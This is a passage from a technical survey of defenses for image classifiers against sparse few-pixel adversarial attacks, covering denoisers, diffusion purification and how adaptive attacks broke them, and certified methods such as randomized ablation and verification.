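The table gives accuracy in percent under Sparse-RS, by the number of queries the attacker could make. All three networks had adversarial training.

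| Network | Clean | Pixels changed | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7 | 3 | 95.5 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| | | 8 | 85.9 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7 | 3 | 64.5 | 52.7 | 39.7 |
| | | 8 | 52.9 | 40.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3 | 3 | 77.7 | 71.7 | 67.8 |
| | | 8 | 70.7 | 61.3 | 53.1 |

Truncation barely reduces clean accuracy, and it doubles accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with eight pixels and 5,000 queries. Every query went through the truncated network, so these attacks did include the defense. But accuracy was still falling as the queries increased, so the last column is only an upper limit. Beliaev and colleagues show how much this can matter with another defense, the Analysis by Synthesis model for MNIST. Its reported accuracy with 12 altered pixels was 78%, and Sparse-RS reduced that to 45%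 with 10,000 queries.

Unless stated otherwise, Beliaev and colleagues also let the attacker change pixels to values up to 100 times beyond the normal range, to match the theory. One such change reduces an ordinary MNIST network to 0% accuracy, but no image file can hold these values, and a defender could clip them. Truncation had a much smaller advantage when pixels were kept in range. A different black-box attack then needed a median of 21 changes against the truncated MNIST network and 13 against the ordinary one.

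Beliaev and colleagues did not run a white-box attack. Sparse-PGD could run directly on the truncated sum, because the sum's derivative with respect to each input is the weight if that input's product is kept and zero if it is dropped. If the zeros stall the attack, replacing the cutoff with a smooth approximation would help, as it would with a hard mask.

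## Learned denoisers and diffusion purification

Median filters, sparse recovery and truncation all apply hand-written rules. A learned denoiser is a neural network trained on many examples to turn damaged images into clean ones. It can use much more information about what images look like than those rules do, but a defender can't tell from its weights which changes it will remove.

### A denoiser trained on the classifier's features

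*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) begins with an ordinary denoiser D, trained to minimize the average absolute difference between the denoised image D(x′) and the clean image x. D uses a U-net, a network that shrinks the image to capture its overall content and then enlarges it again, with links that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. The U-net estimates the perturbation, and the purifier subtracts that estimate from the image.

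The denoiser removed much of the perturbation but didn't restore the correct labels. Under static attacks on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 16/255, it reduced the average error per color value from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. Liao and colleagues found that the classifier's successive layers amplified the small remaining error.

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) saw the same problem in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* when they removed part of the perturbation and left the clean image intact. For a one-step attack at 8/255, removing a random 80% of the perturbation raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images.

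Partial removal could weaken a sparse attack more than a dense one, as with random erasing, because a sparse attack changes only a few pixels, while a dense perturbation has thousands of entries and can still work after losing most of them. Neither paper tested this.

To deal with the amplified error, Liao and colleagues changed what the denoiser learns to match. Their high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD, minimizes

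‖F_l(D(x′)) − F_l(x)‖₁

where F_l is the output of layer l of the classifier, either its last convolutional layer or its raw class scores. Training changes only the denoiser's weights. D no longer has to reproduce every pixel, as long as the classifier responds to the denoised image as it would to the clean one. The training set held 210,000 images, mostly attacked versions of 30,000 ImageNet photographs, with L∞ limits from 1/255 to 16/255.

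HGD won first place in a defense competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference. The paper reports better accuracy under "white-box" attacks, but according to a footnote, these should be called oblivious attacks.

Athalye and Carlini ran ordinary projected gradient descent through both the HGD denoiser and the classifier. At an L∞ limit of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and the system gave the attacker's chosen label on every image. The attack needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because HGD is differentiable and makes no random choices.

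HGD hid no gradients, so the weakness lay in the function itself. The denoiser D and the classifier F form a single deeper network, F(D(x)), and HGD's training set contained no attacks on that network. D learned to undo only the attacks it was trained on, which targeted classifiers without the denoiser.

The break doesn't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would need. The perturbations in HGD's training images never changed a color value by more than 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, so turning a black pixel white is a much larger change than any it learned to remove. HGD might leave such a pixel alone, smear it or erase it. This would be easy to test, because Sparse-PGD could backpropagate through HGD without a substitute gradient.

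### Adding noise, then removing it

Diffusion purification avoids training on particular attacks. A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. It can generate new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts this process partway through, from a noisy copy of the submitted image:

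1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the submitted image x′ with noise: x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* rises.
3. Run the diffusion model backward from t* to 0. Each step removes some noise and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
4. Classify the resulting image x̂.

The method relies on noise swamping a small perturbation but leaving the main shapes visible, so that the model rebuilds the picture without the attack. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise increases. They measure the difference by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

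The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and the defender can't add noise indefinitely. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists results for DiffPure on ImageNet at three noise levels. Raising t* from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under an L∞ attack from 40.6% to 48.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.9%. At 0.4, clean accuracy fell to 61.7% and accuracy under attack to 41.7%.

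A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S

where δ is the attacker's change, γ grows with the noise level, C depends on the number of color values and the required confidence, and S limits the size of the model's output. A purifier that did nothing would have an error of exactly ‖δ‖, so the bound can't show that purification brings the image closer to the original. It also grows with the size of the attacker's changes, unlike the bound for sparse recovery.

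### A sparse change next to the noise

The noise argument assumes a small perturbation, and whether a sparse change counts as small depends on how it is measured. Its size can be compared directly with the noise DiffPure adds at its usual settings. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) ran DiffPure with 100 noise steps. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) used a schedule in which the variance added per step rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps.

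After 100 steps of that schedule, α is about 0.897. If the model scales colors from −1 to 1, as is common, the noise has a standard deviation σ of about 0.17 relative to a picture scaled from 0 to 1. The table compares this noise with three changes to a CIFAR-10 image.

| Change | Change per altered value, in multiples of σ | Euclidean size ‖δ‖ | ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value by 8/255 | 0.19 | 1.74 | 53 |
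| One pixel, full range in all three colors | 5.9 | 1.73 | 52 |
| Ten pixels, full range in all three colors | 5.9 | 5.48 | 523 |

Turning one black pixel white changes an image by about the same Euclidean distance as shifting all 3,072 color values by 8/255, and turning ten black pixels white changes it by about three times as much. The noise easily hides a shift of 8/255 in any one value, but the white pixels still stand out.

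Noise doesn't completely hide even the dense change. Someone who had both the clean image and the attacked one could compare all the values together to decide which had produced a noisy copy, and would be wrong less than once in a million tries. A denoiser can't make this comparison because it doesn't have the clean image, but the calculation shows that the pattern of a dense attack remains in the noisy data. Nie and colleagues' phrase "washed out" describes the individual values better than the image as a whole.

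The last column of the table is the KL divergence between the noisy versions of one clean image and its attacked copy. To lower the ten-pixel change's divergence to that of the dense change, the defender would have to raise σ to about 0.53, which takes about 270 steps instead of 100. Lee and Kim found that clean accuracy fell continuously as the number of steps rose from 30 to 300.

The denoiser might still remove the white pixels, because isolated dots are rare in photographs. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite a formula for an ideal diffusion model that helps to make this precise. In the notation used here, it says that

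Pr(x̂ | x′) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−‖x̂ − x′‖² / (2σ²))

where p(x̂) is the probability density of x̂ among natural images. The model is more likely to produce an image that looks natural, and less likely to produce one far from the submitted image. Going back to the clean picture from the ten-pixel attack multiplies its probability by e⁻⁵²³, compared with e⁻⁵³ for the dense attack. The clean picture has to be more natural than the attacked one by a larger factor than that, or the white pixels will probably stay.

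What the attacker draws affects how much more natural the clean picture is than the attacked one. Ten scattered dots could be so improbable that an ideal model removes them anyway. A solid block might pass for a button or a sign, so the model would be less likely to remove it. Raising a pixel by only 0.3 in each color reduces the probability of restoring it by a factor of about 110, which a slight bias toward smooth areas could outweigh. An ideal diffusion purifier might therefore erase faint dots and keep glaring ones, the reverse of the threshold rule in AEPECKER.

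Real diffusion models only approximate the formula. They train on Gaussian noise, which almost never moves a value by six standard deviations, so their response to a full-range dot is hard to predict from theory. Kassis and colleagues say the purifier dilutes large changes to individual pixels, but their pixel-level attacks on CIFAR-10 changed values by at most 8/255. That is large only compared with neighboring pixels, and the purifier's noise is about five times larger.

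### What happens to a dense attack

In tests on dense attacks, DiffPure moved images further from the clean originals instead of restoring them. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked CIFAR-10 images under an L∞ limit of 8/255 and measured their Euclidean distance from the originals. The average distance was about 1.1 before purification and between 2.8 and 3.6 afterwards, depending on the sampling method. The largest change to any value rose from 0.031 to between 0.24 and 0.32. A measure of visual similarity also got worse, so the purified images were not just slightly shifted copies of the originals.

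*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly found that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths an area, which suppresses or redirects small changes there.

Liu and Wei attribute DiffPure's robustness to randomness and compression. The purifier's own noise affected its output about 170 times as strongly as small changes to the input did. With the noise fixed, the purifier compressed a cloud of slightly different inputs from a radius of about 1.0 to 0.24. The purifier therefore reduces the attacker's influence, even though its output is further from the clean image.

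*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separated the two effects by giving the attacker the same random numbers that the purifier would use. Liu and Wei cite a robust accuracy of 16.8% under this attack. A real attacker wouldn't know these numbers, so the figure doesn't measure a deployed system's robustness, but it suggests that much of the apparent robustness comes from randomness. Liu and Wei's compression result may not carry over to sparse attacks, because they measured it for small perturbations, not isolated dots.

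### Better gradients, lower accuracy

DiffPure is differentiable, but backpropagating through it takes a lot of memory because the denoiser runs many times. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. They reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

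Lee and Kim found that errors in the numerical solver made these gradients less useful to the attacker. They instead computed gradients through a shorter denoising process, which let them backpropagate directly, and ran PGD with averaging over random draws. *ADBM* (2024) computed full gradients, using 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, and got almost the same result as Lee and Kim.

Kassis and colleagues stored the intermediate images and recomputed each denoising step during backpropagation. Others had tried this, but their code contained errors, including a rounding difference that made the denoiser run at slightly different timesteps in the forward and backward passes. Kassis and colleagues fixed these errors and tested each image on ten purifications. The table shows how DiffPure's measured accuracy changed. All results are for CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, though the classifiers differ.

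| Evaluation | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened denoising process | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD, full gradients | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten runs | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten runs correct | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 17.19% |

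The last two rows differ only in how they count a success. Suppose the system misclassifies an attacked image in 20% of independent runs. A single run would be correct 80% of the time, and a majority vote over ten runs would almost always be correct, but all ten runs would be correct only 11% of the time. Requiring all ten to be correct suits cases where an attacker, such as a spammer, can keep resubmitting an image until it works. Majority voting is a different defense that takes roughly ten times as much computation.

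GDMP, a purifier that uses the submitted image to guide the denoising, had a larger drop in accuracy, from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's attack. Kassis and colleagues reduced it to 16.8% measured by majority vote and 7.03% under the strictest count. BPDA with the identity substitute works poorly against diffusion purifiers because they change even clean images considerably, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out. Filters and JPEG compression change images much less.

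MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software omits by default. The attack in the original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient to follow, and the reported accuracy was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues included the second derivatives and measured an accuracy of 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% under the strictest count.

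Correct gradients turned out to matter more than specialized attacks. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, added objectives at intermediate denoising steps to get around vanishing gradients. When Kassis and colleagues reran this attack with their corrected code, it exactly matched plain AutoAttack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under majority voting. On one ImageNet classifier it did worse, leaving 42.2% accuracy compared with 32.8% under AutoAttack.

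Majority voting still partly resisted the pixel-level attacks, so Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes over large areas. It optimizes a separate blurring filter for each position in the image, along with direct changes to the pixels. Instead of the usual L∞ limit, it uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares images by a neural network's features. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on ImageNet and at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with majority voting. It works because smooth changes resemble natural variation, so the denoiser doesn't remove them. A sparse attacker can't make such changes, so this result can't be used to estimate how many pixels a sparse attack would need.

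### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Recent designs try to avoid the trade-off between removing an attack and keeping the picture recognizable. Pei and colleagues add strong noise where the classifier's internal responses are strongest and weak noise elsewhere. Pixel deflection does the opposite and spares the object. Pei and colleagues' approach seems better suited to sparse attacks, which tend to target the areas that most influence the classifier. But a threshold determines where the strong noise stops, and an attacker might find useful pixels just outside that region.

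On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, Pei and colleagues report 93.16% clean accuracy, 80.45% under AutoAttack and 59.38% under PGD with averaging. The PGD figure is the better estimate of robustness. Three adversarially trained networks without a purifier kept 65 to 66% under the same PGD attack but were about five points less accurate on clean images. Pei and colleagues computed the attacker's gradients through a shortened denoising process, so exact gradients could reduce their purifier's accuracy further. They also list DiffPure at 56.84% under PGD, ten points above Lee and Kim's result, so these figures depend heavily on the evaluation.

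Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, smooth the image, then restore detail with a diffusion model trained to sharpen low-resolution pictures. Their method relies on the same fragility of adversarial examples that seems to help pixel deflection. In one ImageNet test, just rounding the color values of attacked images to whole numbers brought accuracy to 38%, and smoothing brought it to 56%. Rounding does nothing to a sparse attack that sets colors to 0 or 255, and smoothing spreads a bright dot over its neighbors, whereas a median filter would discard it.

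*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) uses more noise and corrects the image during denoising so that it stays within a chosen range of distances from the submitted one. It reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at L∞ 4/255, about two points above the previous best. The correction could weaken the defense against sparse attacks, because undoing a few very large changes requires moving far from the submitted image.

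*TARO* (2026) tested its own purifier against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. A version of DiffPure fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the new purifier was reportedly much more robust. The attack averaged over 20 random draws per step, compared with 128 in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kassis and colleagues, so a stronger version of the attack might succeed more often. All four of these evaluations were run by the defenses' own designers.

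### The missing test with a pixel budget

A single literature search found no test of a diffusion purifier against static or adaptive attacks limited by pixel count, but one search is not enough to show that none exists. The L∞ results give no reason to assume that these purifiers resist sparse attacks, but they don't prove that they fail. The calculation above depends on how a real denoiser treats isolated dots.

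A static test would show, with little computation, whether the denoiser really keeps glaring dots and removes faint ones. It would purify each successful Sparse-RS image several times and record how many altered pixels return to roughly their original colors. The test would be repeated with scattered dots, solid blocks and weaker changes.

An adaptive test would take much more computation. Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure at 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on one H100 GPU. At that speed, a Sparse-RS attack with 10,000 queries could take more than 11 hours per image, or nearly five days if the attacker averaged ten purifications per query. Many attacks would finish sooner, and CIFAR-10 images are much smaller. Sparse-PGD could use the corrected gradients from *DiffBreak*. Testing the results by majority vote and with repeated submissions would then give a pixel count for each way of deploying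 the purifier.

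## Random pixel ablation and certified predictions

The purifiers described so far have to remove or repair the altered pixels, and only experiments can show how often they succeed. A classifier doesn't have to find the altered pixels if it uses so few pixels at a time that the altered ones are usually left out. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, built such a classifier and proved how many altered pixels it tolerates on a given image.

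### Voting on a few pixels at a time

To classify an image of d pixels, the system does the following:

1. Draw k pixel positions at random and blank out all the others.
2. Classify what remains with a network trained on images blanked in the same way.
3. Repeat this thousands of times with new positions, and return the label that gets the most votes.

On MNIST, the best setting was k = 45, so each vote depends on less than 6% of the 784 pixels. If an attacker alters eight pixels, about 62% of draws contain none of them, and the network's votes on those draws are the same as for the clean image. Zuo and Zeng's random erasing, by contrast, kept 90% of the pixels.

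The network has to distinguish a blank pixel from a black one, so Levine and Feizi store each gray value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0), which no gray value can produce. Color images get six channels instead of three. Filling the blanks with the dataset's average color works almost as well. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 96.72% to 96.27% and the median certificate from eight pixels to seven.

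Filling the ablated pixels with random values works much worse than marking them as missing, because the network can't tell which pixels are genuine. Guang-He Lee and colleagues published a scheme in the same year that uses random values, and its median certificate on MNIST was four pixels. Pixel deflection also inserts misleading pixels, though far fewer. Levine and Feizi calculated how much information each kind of sample carries about an ImageNet-sized image if every color value is equally likely. An ablated sample carries 116,168 bits and a noisy one about 50,590, although the noisy one keeps slightly more of the original values.

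### From votes to a certificate

Suppose the attacker alters at most ρ pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to draw k pixels from d, and at least C(d−ρ, k) of them avoid every altered pixel. The probability that a draw includes at least one altered pixel is therefore at most

Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k)

On all other draws, the network receives the same input from the clean and attacked images, so the attack can change its vote on at most a share Δ of draws. Let p be the winning label's share of the votes on the clean image. Even if the label loses every vote the attack can change, it keeps a share of at least p − Δ. If p is greater than 1/2 + Δ, the label keeps more than half the votes and no other label can overtake it.

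For d = 784, k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is about 0.378, so the winning share must exceed 0.878. Certifying nine pixels requires a share of 0.914. At 12 pixels, Δ exceeds one half and even a unanimous vote is not enough, so this setting cannot certify more than 11.

The system can't run every possible draw, so it estimates p. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 draws to choose a candidate label, then 10,000 new draws to calculate a lower bound on its share with 95% confidence. If the label wins 9,000 of the 10,000 votes, the bound is about 0.895, which certifies eight pixels. The same 90% share from only 100 draws gives a bound of about 0.836, which certifies six.

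A defender can calculate the certificate without the clean image. If the certificate for the submitted image covers ρ pixels and the attacker changed at most ρ pixels, the clean image is within the certified range, so the classifier gives it the same label. That label can still be wrong, since the classifier also makes mistakes on clean images.

### Choosing how many pixels to keep

Showing the network more pixels makes each vote more accurate but also makes each draw more likely to include an altered pixel. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST. The median certificate is the largest number of altered pixels for which the system both correctly labels and certifies at least half of all test images. The last column follows from the formula for Δ and assumes a unanimous vote.

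| Pixels kept (k) | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Largest possible certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74.90% | 0 | 52 |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.68% | 7 | 17 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.78% | 7 | 8 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | 5 |

With ten pixels kept, a certificate could in principle be large, but the network is wrong or undecided too often for the certificate to reach that size. When 100 are kept, the votes are nearly unanimous on most images, so the formula limits how large the certificate can be.

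Ablation reduces clean accuracy more on color photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same network reached 93.02% without ablation. With k = 75, accuracy was 78.25% and the median certificate was seven pixels. Raising k to 150 increased accuracy to 85.22% but reduced the median certificate to four pixels. Overfitting was part of the problem. At k = 75, the network classified 99.33% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.08% of ablated test images, even though it had almost certainly never received the same combination of pixels twice.

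On 400 ImageNet images with k = 1,000, accuracy was 61.00%, compared with 76.15% for an ordinary network, and the median certificate was 16 of 50,176 pixels. That median is low mainly because 39% of the images count as failures. Among correctly labeled images, the median was 33 pixels, almost the maximum of 34 for this k. A better network would therefore certify more images, but it could add few pixels to certificates that are already near the maximum.

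These budgets are well below the roughly 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 150 to 250 on ImageNet that the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed in tests by Xu and colleagues. Even with a unanimous vote, the network could receive at most 34 of the 1,024 pixels at a time to certify 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. But those attacks were targeted and high-confidence, which takes more pixels. Levine and Feizi cite averages of 8.5 pixels on MNIST and 5.9 on CIFAR-10 for the same type of attack on undefended networks, close to their certificates of eight and seven.

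### Why knowing the defense doesn't help

The proof assumes the most an adaptive attack could achieve, which is that the network gives the attacker's chosen label on every draw that contains an altered pixel. Even then, too few draws are affected to change a certified prediction. BPDA and EOT help an attacker find good pixels and colors, but altering any ρ pixels affects the same number of draws, whatever the colors. Unlike the sparse recovery theorem, this proof covers the label, so a fragile network means fewer certified predictions but does not invalidate the certificates.

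The attacker may know the weights and k, but must not be able to predict which pixel positions the system will draw. An attacker who knew the 10,000 sets of positions in advance could alter the pixels that appear in them most often. The system therefore has to draw new positions after it receives the image.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, a black-box search that tries to change as few pixels as possible. They used 275 images, ten restarts and 10,000 draws per query, and counted an abstention as a successful attack. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defense they considered.

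An ideal attacker would therefore probably need somewhere between the certified eight pixels and the measured 31. Only the upper figure depends on the strength of the attack tested. The base network returns only a label for each draw, so the vote has no useful gradient, and Levine and Feizi did not adapt a gradient attack to it. A stronger search might succeed with fewer pixels, as Sparse-RS did against the Analysis by Synthesis model, another defense in the same comparison.

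### What the certificate leaves open

With 95% confidence, the lower bound on p can be too high for up to one image in 20, and the system may then issue a false certificate. More draws allow a higher confidence level with little reduction in the number of pixels certified. When Levine and Feizi used 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence, the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, describes the same dependence on sampling in methods that add Gaussian noise.

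The proof covers the vote over all possible draws, but the deployed system takes only a sample of them and abstains if the leading labels are too close to separate. It abstained on only 0.45% of clean MNIST images at k = 45. But an attacker who stays within the certified budget may be able to reduce the winning share to just above one half, where 10,000 draws often can't confirm a winner. The attacker can't make the full vote choose a wrong label but might make the system abstain, which matters if a person has to review every abstention.

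The certificate does not cover changes to more than ρ pixels, including slight changes to the whole picture. Computation also limits the method, since one certified prediction takes 11,000 runs of the network and an ordinary prediction takes one.

### Larger and cheaper certificates

Levine and Feizi's main condition treats all votes against the winning label as if they went to a single rival. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, estimate the runner-up's share separately. The winner is then safe if

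(lower bound on the winner's share) − (upper bound on the runner-up's share) > 2Δ

The factor of two is needed because the winner can lose Δ while the runner-up gains it. Suppose that on MNIST with k = 45 the winner has at least 82% of the votes and no rival has more than 5%. The original condition requires Δ to be below 0.32, which certifies six pixels. The new one raises that limit to 0.385, which certifies eight. Levine and Feizi had stated a similar condition but warned that bounding many vote shares at once would make each estimate less precise.

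The table shows certified accuracy, the share of images that the system labels correctly and certifies for the stated number of pixels. Both methods used 100,000 draws and 99.9% confidence on 500 images per dataset, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi | 70.4% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
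| CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues | 74.6% | 69.0% | 63.6% |
| ImageNet, Levine and Feizi | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet, Jia and colleagues | 63.4% | 61.8% | 60.8% |

Jia and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the base network, their certificate is as large as possible for the top label. A sharper formula therefore can't improve it much, and larger certificates require a better network or a different way of dividing up the pixels.

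Their tests also show that L2 certificates give weak guarantees against sparse pixel attacks. Changing r color pixels moves an image by an L2 distance of at most √(3r), so a classifier certified for that distance is also certified for r pixels. The standard method with Gaussian noise certified only 11.8% of CIFAR-10 images for one pixel in this way, and none for four.

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replace the random draws with a fixed division of the image. They train T networks and give each its own set of pixels, spaced evenly across the picture, with no pixel in two sets. An altered pixel can change only one vote, which narrows the winner's lead by at most two. If 60 networks vote for "cat" and 33 for "dog", 13 altered pixels can at worst make the count 47 to 46, so "cat" still wins.

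They also tried a run-off, because a simple count wastes votes for a third label. The first round picks the two leading labels, and in the second, every network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. On CIFAR-10, this raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13. The table compares randomized ablation with two settings of the new method, both using the run-off.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median certificate | Clean accuracy | MNIST: median certificate | Clean accuracy |
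| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levine and Feizi | 7 | 78.3% | 8 | 96.7% |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 | 64.7% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, more accurate setting | 10 | 75.0% | 10 | 96.1% |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, most robust setting | 13 | 62.4% | 12 | 87.2% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd's certificates are exact counts with no sampling error, and they also hold if the attacker tampers with the same pixels in the training images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust setting used 115 networks, each receiving about nine pixels. A certified prediction took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for the method of Jia and colleagues. Training all the networks on one machine took about ten times as long, although the networks can be trained in parallel.

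The main drawback remains lower accuracy on clean images. In Levine and Feizi's tests, a classifier using random ablation labeled 62.4% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, making more than five times as many errors as the undefended network.

### Checking an ordinary network

Both voting schemes replace the classifier with one that is easier to analyze. The aim of verification is instead to prove that an existing network gives the same label to every image within the pixel budget. This is difficult because there are so many possible sets of pixels, about 2.4 trillion sets of five in a 28×28 image.

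To avoid checking every possible attack, verifiers replace the network with a linear function that never overstates the correct label's lead, then calculate how much changing each pixel could reduce that function. For a budget of five pixels, the worst case is the sum of the five largest reductions. If the function is still positive after subtracting that sum, no five-pixel attack on the image can change the network's prediction. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, showed how to calculate this worst case exactly for color images and other bounded inputs. Their method made an existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

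If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into groups of pixels, chosen so that every possible combination falls within at least one group. Four pixels form six pairs, for example, but three groups of three pixels contain all of them. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a second way to split, which fixes one altered position at a time and leaves the rest of the budget free. If neither split is enough, an exact solver checks the remaining cases and may find an adversarial image.

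For five-pixel attacks, Deng and colleagues verified 641 of 740 cases (86.6%) on small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, compared with 375 for the best earlier tool. The 86.6% is not certified accuracy, because they had first removed misclassified images and those with a known attack. One convolutional network classified 94 of 100 MNIST images correctly. They verified 67 of these, and the other 27 had known attacks, so we know whether each image is safe. Randomized ablation can't determine this for every image, because an image that misses its threshold may still be safe.

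Verification doesn't affect clean accuracy, but so far it works only for small networks and small pixel budgets. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues verified four of the ten images they tried with a budget of three pixels. With a budget of five pixels, successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones, on a server with four H100 GPUs. A defender would have to run verification again for each new image they wanted to certify.

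### Sparse training and patch masking

A network trained directly on sparse attacks needs only one run per prediction. Zhong and Liu generate new Sparse-PGD images for every training batch and report that their models resist a range of sparse attacks better than earlier models did. Training with PGD₀ had worked poorly because a network that learns to resist a weak attack can remain vulnerable to a strong one. Generating strong attacks throughout training is slow, and *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found that shortcuts can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist only the quick attack used in training. Even when training goes well, a better attack can lower the network's measured robust accuracy, though a valid certificate would still hold.

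Defenses against adversarial patches can certify predictions against larger altered areas because they assume that the altered pixels form one compact region. A masking defense covers parts of the image in turn and compares the predictions, with masks placed so that any patch of the assumed size falls entirely under at least one of them. *CertMask* (2025) works on choosing such masks efficiently, and *MRCert* (2026) treats another design, PatchCURE, as the strongest masking baseline. No single mask would cover all the altered pixels if they were scattered over the whole image.

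Hammoudeh and Lowd measured how much assumptions about an attack's shape matter, using patch defenses based on voting and small image regions. On CIFAR-10, one defense certified between 0% and 72.7% of images against 24-pixel rectangles, depending only on the rectangle's shape. Another, BagCert, ranged from 43.1% to 60.2%. Their own method certified 41.6% against any 24 pixels, regardless of their arrangement.
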